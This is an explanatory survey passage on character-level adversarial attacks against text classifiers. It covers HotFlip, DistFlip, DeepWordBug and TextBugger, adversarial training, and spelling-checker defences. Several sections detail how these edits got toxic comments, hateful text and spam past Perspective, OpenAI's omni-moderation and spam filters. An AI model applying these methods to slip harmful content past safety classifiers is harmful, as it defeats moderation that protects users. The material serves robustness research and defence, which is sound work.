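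*KeySense* (2026) takes its errors from an even closer record of typing. Eight volunteers typed 1,752 words on a tablet with all ten fingers resting on the screen, and saw dots instead of letters so that they wouldn't stop to correct themselves. The recordings showed how far a finger lands from the middle of each key, and which resting fingers touch the screen by accident when another one moves. A generator used these patterns to produce 146,331 training pairs for a spelling corrector. The individual errors are realistic, but the number of errors per word is deliberately unrealistic. A word of up to six letters is about equally likely to have no errors, one or two, so that the corrector trains on enough hard cases.

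MulTypo, Typoist and *KeySense* all model what fingers do, so they don't model misspellings based on how a word sounds, such as *Trozdem*. The human data behind Typoist and *KeySense* has the same gap, because participants copied words and sentences that they could see correctly spelt, which gave them little opportunity to make errors from not knowing the spelling. Errors of this kind made up a third of Belinkov and Bisk's German sample.

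## How are the edits chosen when the attacker can see inside the model?

MulTypo and the other generators put errors where a typist might make them, but an attacker wants the errors that do the most damage. Testing every single-character substitution in a 44-character sentence, with an alphabet of 80 symbols, takes about 3,500 runs of the model. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) introduced a white-box attack that estimates the effects of all those substitutions from one run and one gradient calculation.

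In one example, a news-topic classifier gives the label World news, with 57% confidence, to a story about the centenary of Soweto that mentions "a mood of optimism". Changing *mood* to *mooP* changes the label to Science/Technology, with 95% confidence.

### Estimating the effect of a substitution

HotFlip represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet, where the entry for the character in the text is 1 and the rest are 0. The attacker measures damage by the loss J, which rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label. A backward pass, the calculation also used in training, then computes the gradient of J. The gradient has one number for each entry in these vectors, including entries for symbols that aren't in the text. That number is the rate at which J would rise if the entry increased slightly.

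Replacing character *a* with character *b* lowers the entry for *a* from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for *b* from 0 to 1. The estimate is therefore

estimated rise in J = (gradient entry for *b*) − (gradient entry for *a*).

The table gives a gradient for the word *mood*, with the alphabet cut down to five letters. All the values are invented.

| Position | Current letter | d | m | n | o | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
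| 1 | m | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | o | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 | o | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | d | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The largest estimated rise comes from changing the final *d* to *n*, which gives 0.8 − (−0.3) = 1.1. But the result is *moon*, and HotFlip rejects edits that produce a word in its vocabulary because they are more likely to change the meaning. The next best edit changes the *d* to *p*, which gives 0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9, so the attack picks *moop*. The entry for *p* is higher at position 2, but replacing the *o* there gives an estimated rise of only 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

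HotFlip treats an insertion as a series of substitutions, because every later letter moves one place to the right. Inserting a *p* before the *d* of *mood* gives *moopd*. Position 4 changes from *d* to *p*. The model pads short words with blanks, so position 5 changes from a blank to *d*. If the change at position 4 contributes 0.9, and the invented entries at position 5 are 0.2 for the blank and 0.1 for *d*, the total is 0.9 + (0.1 − 0.2) = 0.8. A deletion works the same way, but the later letters move left and a blank fills the end.

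The total for an insertion or deletion near the start of a long word includes many substitutions, so HotFlip divides each total by √(2N), where N is the number of substitutions. *Moop* gets 0.9/√2 ≈ 0.64 and *moopd* gets 0.8/√4 = 0.40, so the plain substitution, *moop*, scores higher.

When one edit isn't enough, the attacker can apply the best one, recompute the gradient and repeat. HotFlip usually uses beam search, a more thorough method that keeps several of the most promising edit sequences at each step and extends all of them. Keeping b sequences and making up to r edits takes about b × r runs of the model and as many backward passes. A beam search that computed the exact loss of every candidate would need about b × r × L × |V| runs, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet.

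### Why the estimate can be wrong

The gradient is the slope of the loss at the original text, and HotFlip extends that slope in a straight line to the edited text. In symbols, if v is the change to the one-hot vectors,

J(x + v) ≈ J(x) + ∇J(x) · v.

This first-order approximation is accurate for tiny changes, but replacing a letter is a large change. Going from *mood* to *moop* in small steps would mean passing through inputs whose last letter is 90% *d* and 10% *p*, then 80% and 20%, and so on. Nobody can type these mixtures, and the model was not trained on them. If the loss rises steeply at the start of this path and then levels off, HotFlip overestimates the edit's effect. If the loss starts flat and climbs later, HotFlip misses an edit that would have worked.

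Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, measured the estimate's error on German sentences. In every word, they made the substitution estimated to raise the loss most, then compared the estimated rise for each sentence with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both ranked the sentences in the same order. They also improved the beam search by scoring each sequence with its true loss so far and using the estimate only for the next edit.

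The gradient method ranks edits imperfectly, but this weakens the attack only slightly. In a dissertation that includes the HotFlip work, Ebrahimi (2018) compared the attack with a beam search that computed exact losses. Both fooled the classifier on every text in the sample. A single edit was enough for 59% of the texts with exact losses and 34% with the gradient method, which needed about one more edit on average. But the gradient method was about 90 times faster. On texts that took three or more edits, it averaged 2.7 seconds, compared with 705 seconds for the exact search.

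### Results on news stories and translation

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran their main experiment on AG's News, which has 120,000 training and 7,600 test stories on four topics. Their classifier is a character-level model much like Belinkov and Bisk's charCNN.

The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters in a story. On average, changing 4.18% was enough to produce a wrong label with at least 50% confidence. The attack also succeeded on more than 90% of stories when the wrong label had to reach 90% confidence. About four in five edits were substitutions, and there were twice as many deletions as insertions.

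A black-box attacker that tried random substitutions and queried the classifier did much worse than HotFlip. In two other comparisons reported by Ebrahimi, making as many edits as HotFlip but at random fooled the classifier only 2.7% of the time, and a beam search guided by random numbers instead of gradients fooled it 6.2% of the time. HotFlip's success therefore comes almost entirely from the gradient rather than the search. However, these two are weak baselines because neither uses the classifier's outputs to work out which words matter.

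Gradients help less when a model is so fragile that almost any edit breaks it. In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues edited every word of French, German and Czech sentences. BLEU fell to between 3.9 and 6.3 with gradient-chosen edits and to between 4.3 and 7.0 with random ones. The difference was much larger when the attacker wanted to cause a particular mistake. Removing one chosen word from the translation of a German sentence took 1.9 character edits on average with gradients and 6.5 without. In another attack, replacing *Psychotherapeut* with *Psy6hothearpeiut* turned "therapist" into "psychopath" in the English translation.

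People named the topics of edited news stories almost as accurately as those of unedited ones, with a median accuracy of 85.71% compared with 87.49%. But HotFlip doesn't imitate typing errors, and edits such as *mooP* for *mood* or *N\TO* for *NATO* are easy to notice even when the meaning is clear.

### Training on the chosen edits

Because HotFlip is fast, Ebrahimi and colleagues could use it for adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked texts with their correct labels. They changed 20% of the characters in each training text, all at once after a single backward pass. They then attacked the resulting model with the full beam search, using substitutions only.

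| Added to training | Error on clean text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Numerical noise in the letter vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random substitutions | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip substitutions | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on random substitutions gave almost no protection against an attack that searches for the few edits a model still gets wrong. Training on HotFlip's own edits helped much more and even improved accuracy on clean text, but the attack still succeeded on more than two thirds of the stories. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute its remaining success to the quick attack used in training being weaker than the beam search used in the test.

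Chosen edits may also prepare a model for natural misspellings. In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on substitutions, insertions, deletions and swaps, in the proportions found in Belinkov and Bisk's lists of real errors. The table gives BLEU scores on text containing those natural errors:

| Training text | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19.17 | 17.24 | 13.55 |
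| Random edits | 21.59 | 20.22 | 14.15 |
| Gradient-chosen edits | 23.65 | 21.72 | 15.57 |

The model trained on gradient-chosen edits did best in all three languages, though part of its lead may come from also training on the clean sentences.

### Why subword tokenisation complicates the method

HotFlip suits models that read characters because the gradient then has an entry for every letter. These models also build a vector for any string, so a misspelling's vector can be close to that of the wrong word. After one edit turned *local* into *loral*, the five words with the most similar vectors included *moral* and *coral* but not *local*.

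BERT and most large language models receive subword tokens instead. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of *boston*, which is a single token. Changing the *t* to *f* gives *bosfon*, which splits into *bo*, *sf* and *on*. The gradient has entries for replacing the token *boston* with other tokens, but none for replacing its *t*, because the model never receives the *t* separately. The edit also adds two tokens, which shifts everything after it, whereas HotFlip's formula compares symbols at fixed positions.

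Attackers can still apply the formula to whole tokens, though this usually changes words instead of misspelling them. In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) test a summarisation model this way, replacing up to five tokens in each text. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) traces a line of gradient-guided attacks from HotFlip to recent searches for prompts that steer large language models.

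The simplest way to keep the attack at the level of letters is to use the gradient only to pick the word, as *Adv-BERT* and the white-box variant of TextBugger do. Liu and colleagues use the gradient to choose the new letters too. They force the tokeniser to split a vulnerable word into at least three pieces, then search for a replacement for the middle piece, penalising candidates that look different from the original or differ from it in length. *Dallas*, split into *da*, *ll* and *as*, can become *da11as*, with two digit ones. The search is slow. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, which proposes a gradient-free attack called Charmer, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran Liu and colleagues' method against BERT on AG's News. It succeeded on 86.7% of stories but took an average of 174 seconds for each.

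In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) find edits for adversarial training with a method that needs less computation. They pick one type of edit, such as deletion, and list every version of the text that it can produce. They tokenise each version z and look up its vectors, E(z). They then train on the version with the largest value of g · (E(z) − E(x)), where E(x) holds the original text's vectors and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to them. This applies HotFlip's estimate to the tokens that result from an edit instead of to the letters.

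The straight-line approximation is least reliable when an edit breaks a token, such as *card* becoming *c* and *rd*. Cohen and colleagues point out that such an edit moves the vectors far from the original, and the approximation gets worse with distance. Training on the chosen edits still raised accuracy on word pairs with a deleted letter from 60.7% to 65.1%, and on pairs with swapped letters from 56.8% to 62.8%. The experiment doesn't include a model trained on randomly chosen misspellings, so the gain may come from training on any misspellings rather than from using the gradient to choose them.

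### Training a second model to imitate HotFlip

HotFlip starts from scratch on every text and needs the target model's gradients. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) removed both limits in *White-to-Black* by training a second network to predict which edits HotFlip would make.

They trained their own classifier to recognise toxic comments, using 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions. They then ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments until the classifier gave each less than a 15% chance of being toxic. Each edit became a training example. If HotFlip changed *stupid* to *stupjd*, the example paired the comment before the edit with the position of the *i* and the new letter *j*. The second network, DistFlip, learned from tens of thousands of these examples to choose a position and a replacement letter from the comment alone, so it needs no gradients when it attacks.

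The best version of DistFlip learned from a slower form of HotFlip that uses gradients only to shortlist edits, then runs the classifier on the shortlist. To change the classifier's label, this slower form needed 3.2 edits per comment, ordinary HotFlip about 4.5, DistFlip 5.1, and random editing 56. DistFlip was 19 to 39 times faster than ordinary HotFlip, depending on how many sequences HotFlip's beam search kept.

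Gil and colleagues then attacked Perspective, a Google service that scores how likely readers are to find a comment abusive or rude. They had no access to its model. They used DistFlip to edit each of 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer classified it as toxic, which took 5.0 edits on average. The mean Perspective score fell from 0.90 to 0.67. Changing *die* to *dke* in "to be driven away and die" lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.32. In a separate check of edited comments, people still judged 87.6% toxic, compared with 89.8% of unedited toxic comments.

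Gil and colleagues counted scores above 0.7 as toxic, scores below 0.3 as non-toxic and scores in between as uncertain. The edits removed the toxic label from 42% of the comments, but many of these may have become uncertain rather than non-toxic, since the mean score stayed close to 0.7.

DistFlip's edits worked on Perspective, a model they weren't designed for, which is somewhat surprising. When Ebrahimi tried HotFlip's edited news stories on a different character-level classifier, the classifier's error rate was 12.2%, compared with 9.6% for random edits and 9.1% for unedited stories. Attacks on toxicity classifiers may transfer better because toxicity often depends on one or two offensive words that any classifier has to recognise, while clues to a story's topic are spread throughout the text. Gil and colleagues did not try random misspellings of those offensive words on Perspective, so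 their experiment can't separate the effect of DistFlip's choice of letters from the effect of misspelling the right word.

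## How are the edits chosen when the attacker sees only the output?

An attacker who can't compute gradients can send altered copies of a text to a model and compare the outputs. Many services return a confidence score with each label, and a drop in that score shows that an edit weakened the model's prediction. Two attacks that rely on these scores, DeepWordBug (Gao and colleagues) and TextBugger (Li, Ji and colleagues, *TEXTBUGGER*, 2018), are still widely used.

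Both attacks rank the words of a text by how much each one affects the output, then misspell the highest-ranked words. This keeps the number of queries manageable because a text has far fewer words than possible edits.

### Ranking the words of a short review

Suppose a classifier gives the review "Slow start but superb ending" a 90% chance of being positive. F is the probability the model gives to the label "positive". Gao and colleagues propose four ways to score the word xᵢ in a text of n words.

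The replace-1 score exchanges the word for one that the model doesn't know and measures the drop:

R1S(xᵢ) = F(x₁ … xᵢ … xₙ) − F(x₁ … unknown … xₙ).

The temporal head score compares the text up to and including the word with the text that stops just before it:

THS(xᵢ) = F(x₁ … xᵢ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

The temporal tail score does the same with the end of the text:

TTS(xᵢ) = F(xᵢ … xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ).

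The combined score adds the head and tail scores, with a weight λ that the attacker sets:

CS(xᵢ) = THS(xᵢ) + λ · TTS(xᵢ).

The table applies these formulas to the review, with λ = 1. All the values are invented, including the 0.50 that the model gives to an empty text.

| Word | Replace-1 | Temporal head | Temporal tail | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.90 − 0.94 = −0.04 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 | 0.90 − 0.93 = −0.03 | −0.23 |
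| start | 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.01 | 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 | 0.93 − 0.93 = 0.00 | −0.05 |
| but | 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06 | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.93 − 0.95 = −0.02 | 0.13 |
| superb | 0.90 − 0.38 = 0.52 | 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48 | 0.95 − 0.52 = 0.43 | 0.91 |
| ending | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02 | 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02 | 0.04 |

*Superb* ranks first under every formula, so the attacker misspells it, perhaps as *supreb*. A word-level model treats *supreb* as an unknown word, so the probability falls to 0.38, the value already measured for the replace-1 score, and the label changes to negative.

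The formulas rank the other words differently. *But* ranks second on the head score because it softens the bad opening, and near the bottom on the tail score because that score excludes everything before the word.

Against a word-level model, the replace-1 score gives the exact effect of the first misspelling, whereas HotFlip only estimates it. The score is less reliable for later edits because it is computed on the unedited text. Once *superb* is misspelled, *ending* may matter more or less than before. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to ranking words by deleting them, since a deletion also changes the context of the remaining words.

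The method also depends on the service returning scores. If it returns only labels, removing one word from a long review usually won't change the label, so almost every word will look equally unimportant. Researchers have developed separate attacks for services that return only labels.

### DeepWordBug's edits and budget

After ranking the words, DeepWordBug goes down the list and makes a small random edit to each one. The attacker decides in advance whether to swap, substitute, delete or insert letters, so *Computer* can become *Comptuer*, *Computnr*, *Compter* or *Comnputer*.

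The attack continues until the total edit distance reaches a fixed budget, which was 30 in the main experiments. It never checks whether the label has already changed, so it uses the whole budget even if the first edit changed it.

Thirty edits is a lot for a short text. Stories in AG's News average 41 words, so 30 substitutions misspell about three quarters of the words in an average story. Emails in the Enron collection average 190 words, so the same number of substitutions misspells about 16%.

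The choice of edit hardly matters against a word-level model, because all four edits produce unknown words. Gao and colleagues also found that varying the size of the model's word list from 5,000 to 20,000 words made little difference.

Against a character-level model, DeepWordBug ranks single characters and replaces the highest-ranked ones with spaces. In a news story about a Saudi trial, *could* became *co ld* and *reform* became *ref rm*. The model's label changed from World (82% confidence) to Sci/Tech (81%).

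### Results on eight datasets

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on news stories, encyclopedia entries, questions sorted by topic, four sets of customer reviews, and the Enron emails, where the task was to detect spam. They attacked a word-level LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary, and a character-level CNN, which scans the text with filters as charCNN does.

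The table shows the average share of the original accuracy that each method removed with a budget of 30. A fall from 90% to 45% counts as a 50% loss.

| How the attacker chose what to edit | Word-level LSTM | Character-level CNN |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| By size of gradient | 16.5% | 22.1% |
| Replace-1 score | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Temporal head score | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Temporal tail score | 68.1% | 31.8% |
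| Combined score | 64.4% | 30.4% |

The paper's headline losses, 68% for the LSTM and 48% for the CNN, come from using the best formula for each model. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of model a service runs would probably do best with the replace-1 score, which works well on both. The head and tail scores were designed for networks that process text in order, and the head score did no better than random choice against the CNN.

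With the tail score, the LSTM's accuracy fell below random guessing on five of the eight datasets. On two-class Yelp reviews, it fell from 95.9% to 34.5%.

The gradient baseline is weaker than HotFlip because it uses the gradient only to pick a word, then misspells that word at random. Its published average accuracy loss for the LSTM is also too low. On AG's News, accuracy falls from 90.5% to 48.5%, a relative loss of 46%, but the table gives the loss as 10.13%. The next row has the same percentage, so this looks like a copying error. Correcting it raises the average loss from 16.5% to about 21%, still far below DeepWordBug's.

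The result for random edits on AG's News is also odd. Thirty misspellings should leave the LSTM only about eleven recognisable words in an average story, yet its accuracy fell by just over one point, to 89.3%. DeepWordBug, allowed the same number of edits, reduced it to 21.3%. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, random typos in roughly a quarter of the words clearly harmed BERT's performance. The average loss of 7% for random edits may therefore understate the harm they can do.

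### Spam and the unknown-word symbol

On the Enron emails, random edits reduced the LSTM's accuracy by 30%, far more than on any other dataset. This is probably because about 70% of the unknown words in this collection occur in spam, so the model can learn to treat an unknown word as a sign of spam, whatever the word was meant to be.

This bias works against spammers, because each misspelling makes a message look more like spam, but it helps an attacker who wants a filter to block legitimate mail. Gao and colleagues found that the attack worked better in that direction. The overall fall in accuracy, from 96.4% to 25.8% with the tail score, includes both spam that was let through and legitimate mail that was marked as spam.

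Spammers can still benefit if they misspell the right words. In an advertisement for refinancing, changing *news* to *nwes* and *thousands* to *thuosands* lowered the spam score from 1.00 to 0.14.

Setting aside emails that the filter labels with low confidence would catch few of the attacks, because about 90% of the successful ones on the Enron emails produced a wrong label with more than 90% confidence.

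### How TextBugger searches

TextBugger makes fewer edits because it compares several for each word and stops as soon as the label changes. In the black-box version it proceeds as follows:

1. It splits the text into sentences and classifies each one separately. It drops any sentence whose label differs from that of the whole text, and sorts the rest by the model's confidence.
2. Within the top sentence, it deletes one word at a time. A word's score is the drop in confidence, F(w₁ … wₘ) − F(w₁ … wⱼ₋₁, wⱼ₊₁ … wₘ).
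3. It takes the word with the highest score, makes five altered versions and keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most.
4. It checks the new text. If the label has changed and the text is still similar enough to the original, the attack has succeeded. If the similarity has fallen too far, the attack gives up. Otherwise it moves to the next word, and then to the next sentence.

The first step saves queries on long reviews, where many sentences describe the plot and only a few express an opinion. It would save none on *Slow start but superb ending*, because that review is a single sentence.

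The five edits and their limits are:

| Edit | *Foolish* becomes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | f oolish | Only in words of fewer than six letters |
| Delete a letter | folish | Never the first or last letter |
| Swap neighbouring letters | fooilsh | Never the first or last letter, and only in words of more than four letters |
| Use a look-alike or a neighbouring key | fo0lish | None |
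| Replace the whole word | silly | One of the five words with the closest vectors |

The attack inserts spaces only into short words because a long word might split into two real words. However, Li and colleagues give *f oolish* as their example, even though *foolish* has seven letters.

Replacing a whole word can change as little as one character, though it isn't usually considered a character-level edit. In one film review, the closest word to *no* was *No*, and the capital letter helped change the label.

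To measure similarity, TextBugger uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector. If p and q are the vectors of the original and edited texts, their similarity is

S(p, q) = (p · q) / (‖p‖ × ‖q‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Li and colleagues set the minimum at 0.8. A high score is only indirect evidence that the meaning has survived, since the encoder is itself a language-processing model and may misread a misspelling. They therefore also tested the texts on people, who still labelled nearly all of them correctly.

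### The white-box version

When the attacker has the model's parameters, TextBugger skips the sentence step and ranks the words with the Jacobian. This is a table of derivatives showing how the confidence in each label responds to a small change in each word's input. The importance of word xᵢ is the entry for the correct label y:

C(xᵢ) = ∂F_y(x) / ∂xᵢ.

The rest of the attack stays the same, so the gradient picks the word and the model's actual output picks the edit.

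Li and colleagues tried this version on three models they had trained on IMDB film reviews. The attack succeeded on 95.2% of reviews with logistic regression (a simple classifier that adds up weighted evidence), 90.5% with a CNN and 86.7% with an LSTM. It changed between 4.2% and 6.9% of the words on average. Random edits to 10% of the words succeeded on fewer than 3% of reviews.

### Commercial sentiment services

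Li and colleagues tested the black-box version on ten sentiment-analysis products, most of them online services. They ran both attacks on IMDB reviews, which average 216 words, and on Rotten Tomatoes reviews, which average 32. The table gives attack success rates, and the last column gives the average share of words that TextBugger changed in the IMDB reviews. DeepWordBug always changed 10% of the words.

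| Product | IMDB, DeepWordBug | IMDB, TextBugger | Short reviews, DeepWordBug | Short reviews, TextBugger | Words changed by TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 43.6% | 70.1% | 67.3% | 86.9% | 1.9% |
| IBM Watson | 34.5% | 97.1% | 70.8% | 98.8% | 8.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 56.3% | 100.0% | 71.3% | 96.8% | 5.7% |
| Amazon AWS | 68.1% | 100.0% | 69.1% | 95.7% | 1.2% |
| Facebook fastText | 67.0% | 85.4% | 37.0% | 65.5% | 5.0% |
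| ParallelDots | 79.6% | 92.0% | 76.6% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| TheySay | 9.5% | 94.3% | 56.3% | 90.2% | 4.1% |
| Aylien | 63.8% | 90.0% | 65.2% | 94.1% | 1.4% |
| TextProcessing | 57.3% | 97.2% | 38.1% | 87.0% | 8.9% |
| Mashape | 31.1% | 65.7% | 73.6% | 94.8% | 6.1% |

Against Amazon's service, changing two or three words in a long review was usually enough. The attack took 4.6 seconds per review, while DeepWordBug took 44.

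TextBugger does better in every comparison, but DeepWordBug had to stop after misspelling 10% of the words, while TextBugger could continue until the similarity fell too low. TextBugger changed less than 10% of the words on average in every row, so extra edits can't explain the whole gap. They may explain part of it for Watson and TextProcessing, where the averages are close to 9% and some reviews probably needed more than 10%.

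TextBugger can also replace whole words, which DeepWordBug can't do. This probably explains only a small part of the gap, because Li and colleagues report that word replacement was among the least used of the five edits. It may matter more that TextBugger tests every edit on the model and keeps the most damaging one, while DeepWordBug makes its edits without testing them.

The services also responded to different edits, so the type of edit matters more against these services than it did against the word-level LSTM. The attack most often inserted spaces against Azure and Amazon, and replaced letters with look-alikes or neighbouring keys against Watson and fastText.

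These results apply to the services as they were in 2018. The companies told Li and colleagues they would fix the problems in their next versions. TextBugger also fooled toxicity classifiers. Spelling correction weakened both attacks considerably.

### Reusing edited texts on other models

An attacker who can make only a few queries can prepare a text on one model and send it to another. Gao and colleagues tested this with DeepWordBug on four LSTMs, which differed in reading direction and initial word vectors. The altered texts lowered accuracy from about 90% to between 20% and 50% on models that the attacker had never queried.

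The test was easy for the attack because all four networks took whole words as input and treated every misspelling as an unknown word. Each text also contained 30 edits, many more than it takes to make most models err.

TextBugger's texts have just enough edits to fool the model they were made for, and they transferred less well to other models. Of the IMDB texts made for one of the three offline models, 14% to 29% fooled another of the three, and 14% to 31% fooled Google, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon or fastText. For the short reviews, the range for those five was 16% to 40%.

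Even these rates may overstate the transfer, because the services also misclassified some unedited reviews. Amazon misclassified 24.7% of the unedited IMDB reviews and between 19.0% and 25.1% of the transferred texts. If the rates for transferred texts include reviews that it would have misclassified anyway, they are not evidence of transfer. The evidence is better for Azure, which misclassified 10.4% of the unedited IMDB reviews and between 24.8% and 31.4% of the transferred texts.

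Transfer also affects how to interpret the two papers' tests of adversarial training. Gao and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 DeepWordBug texts along with the originals, which raised its accuracy on attacked texts from about 12% to 62%. Li and colleagues added 2,000 attacked texts to the IMDB training set. The retrained LSTM misclassified 11.6% of the adversarial texts, compared with the attack's original success rate of 86.7%.

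That second figure counts the adversarial texts that still fooled the retrained model. If those texts came from attacks on the old model, the test measures how well they transfer to the retrained one. A fresh attack on the retrained model could do much better, as HotFlip did against the news classifier that Ebrahimi and colleagues had retrained.

### Newer models and tighter limits on queries

Researchers still use TextBugger and DeepWordBug, partly because TextAttack, a free software library, includes them. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) tests its defence with TextBugger and two attacks that replace words, explaining that the library offers little support for methods published after 2021. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) uses the library to run TextBugger and DeepWordBug as baselines for a new attack on misinformation detectors.

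In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, the most direct rerun on a current commercial product, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) attacked the September 2024 version of omni-moderation, OpenAI's service for flagging harmful text. They used three sets of 120 hateful texts written by language models.

DeepWordBug got between 67% and 76% of the texts past the service, and TextBugger between 77% and 81%. DeepWordBug needed about 100 queries per text and TextBugger between 138 and 185. Making that many queries with a free account took roughly one to three minutes.

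TextBugger's lead over DeepWordBug is much smaller here than in 2018. It led by 4 to 12 percentage points on omni-moderation, and on TweetHate, an openly available detector, DeepWordBug did slightly better on one of the three sets. In 2018, TextBugger had led by 12 to 85 points on the IMDB reviews across the ten sentiment products. The texts and models differ, but the comparison suggests that the 2018 test conditions put DeepWordBug at a disadvantage.

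Becker and colleagues also show how much these rates depend on the choice of texts. The earlier study they repeated had used a lower threshold to select hateful texts than to judge whether an attack had succeeded, so 5% of its texts counted as successes before anyone edited them. On a fresh random sample, the attacks' success rates were about 6 percentage points lower on average.

Limiting the number of queries weakens both attacks. Liu and colleagues allowed 100 queries per text and obtained these success rates:

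| Texts | BERT, DeepWordBug | BERT, TextBugger | LSTM, DeepWordBug | LSTM, TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 37.8% | 45.9% | 50.7% | 62.0% |
| AG's News | 23.5% | 27.6% | 44.1% | 50.7% |
| IMDB | 16.5% | 13.6% | 29.6% | 16.4% |

DeepWordBug's low rates on IMDB are easy to explain, since ranking every word of a 216-word review takes more than 200 queries. TextBugger as published ranks one sentence at a time, so it could start editing sooner, but it did even worse. The study's three TextBugger results for Yelp reviews are the same numbers as for the short film reviews, in a different order, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

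Liu and colleagues also attacked a version of BERT they had trained on examples generated with HotFlip. The training gave no protection against either black-box attack. On AG's News, DeepWordBug succeeded on 27.0% of stories and TextBugger on 29.3%, slightly more than on ordinary BERT.

They then ran TextBugger on two online sentiment services, using 100 Yelp reviews and again a limit of 100 queries. Its success rate was 56.5% against Alibaba's service and 17.5% against Google's. In 2018 the rate for Google had been at least 70%. It is unclear how much of the drop is due to Google's newer model, because the earlier attack used different reviews and had no such limit on queries.

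*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested attacks on a classifier that judges long answers to questions. The classifier was built on ModernBERT, a relative of BERT that accepts much longer texts. DeepWordBug changed the classifier's prediction on 25% of the test items, and TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, changed it on 15.6%. The texts that DeepWordBug edited to fool the ModernBERT classifier also lowered the performance of GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, by roughly 10%.

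Some models are so sensitive to an unfamiliar kind of character that the attacker doesn't need to rank the words. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) added diacritics, the small marks that show vowels in Arabic, to tweets that had none, without working out which words mattered most. The accuracy of AraBERT, a version of BERT for Arabic, fell from 94% to 2%. MARBERT's fell only from 99% to 94%; it had been trained on tweets and on several dialects.

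## Why does a spelling checker expose most of these edits, and which does it miss?

DeepWordBug and TextBugger cause errors in large part by turning an important word into a string outside the model's vocabulary. A basic spelling checker flags every string missing from its word list, so it usually catches these edits. People are less reliable. When Li and colleagues asked people to mark suspicious words in TextBugger's texts, the participants found 30% of the changes and 38% of the original writers' own errors.

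### How rarely an edit produces a real word

Even if all 50,000 words in a dictionary had seven letters, only one in 160,000 of the roughly 8 billion seven-letter strings would be a word.

Attackers don't type random strings, though. They start from a word and change it slightly. *Foolish* has 382 variants at an edit distance of 1:

- 6 deletions, because removing either *o* gives the same string
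- 175 substitutions, because each of the seven letters has 25 possible replacements
- 201 insertions, because 26 letters can go in eight places, and 7 of the 208 results are duplicates

If words were spread evenly among all possible strings, the expected number of words among these 382 variants would be about 0.002. Large dictionaries contain at least two, *coolish* and *poolish* (a bread starter). The estimate is about a thousand times too low because words resemble one another. A checker would still flag roughly 380 of the variants.

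Short words have many more neighbours. *Form* has 230 variants at distance 1, and at least a dozen are everyday words, including *for*, *firm*, *farm*, *fork*, *fort*, *worm*, *norm*, *foam* and *forum*. Swapping two letters gives *from*. Some words that decide a review's label are just as short. *Bad* is one letter away from *bat*, *bag*, *bed* and *band*.

An attacker can deliberately change a word into a similar real word, but readers may then misunderstand the text too. HotFlip forbids such edits, which avoids this problem but leaves only strings that a checker with the same vocabulary would flag.

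The argument is weaker if the checker's word list is longer than the model's. *Thew*, a rare word for muscular strength, is in large dictionaries but may be missing from a model's list. Changing *the* to *thew* would then get past the checker and still give the model an unknown word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) report in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* that a researcher proposed small dictionaries for a similar reason in 1986, but that a 1989 study found larger ones more useful in practice.

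Small dictionaries miss too many legitimate words. One with 100,000 entries lacked 27% of the distinct words in a collection of web queries, including *google* and *xbox*. Google researchers instead used the ten million most frequent strings from a large sample of web pages, which inevitably included many misspellings. According to lecture slides from Stanford University, a larger dictionary is better only up to a point. An attacker could look for misspellings common enough to be on a list like Google's.

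### From flagging to correcting

Flagging a misspelling is enough if a person will check the text or the system can refuse it. A classifier that has to label every text automatically needs the original word, and recovering that word is harder because several words may be close to the flagged string.

*A Statisticle Speling Korrecter* (Programming Praxis, 2009) describes a simple method by the computer scientist Peter Norvig. If a word occurs in a large body of text, the program leaves it alone. Otherwise it picks the most frequent word one edit away. If there is none, it picks the most frequent word two edits away, and if there is none of those either, it returns the original word unchanged.

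This method never corrects a misspelling that is itself a word. It can also choose the wrong correction for an unknown string. For example, TextBugger's *folish* is one edit from both *foolish* and *polish*, so the program picks whichever is more frequent in its text.

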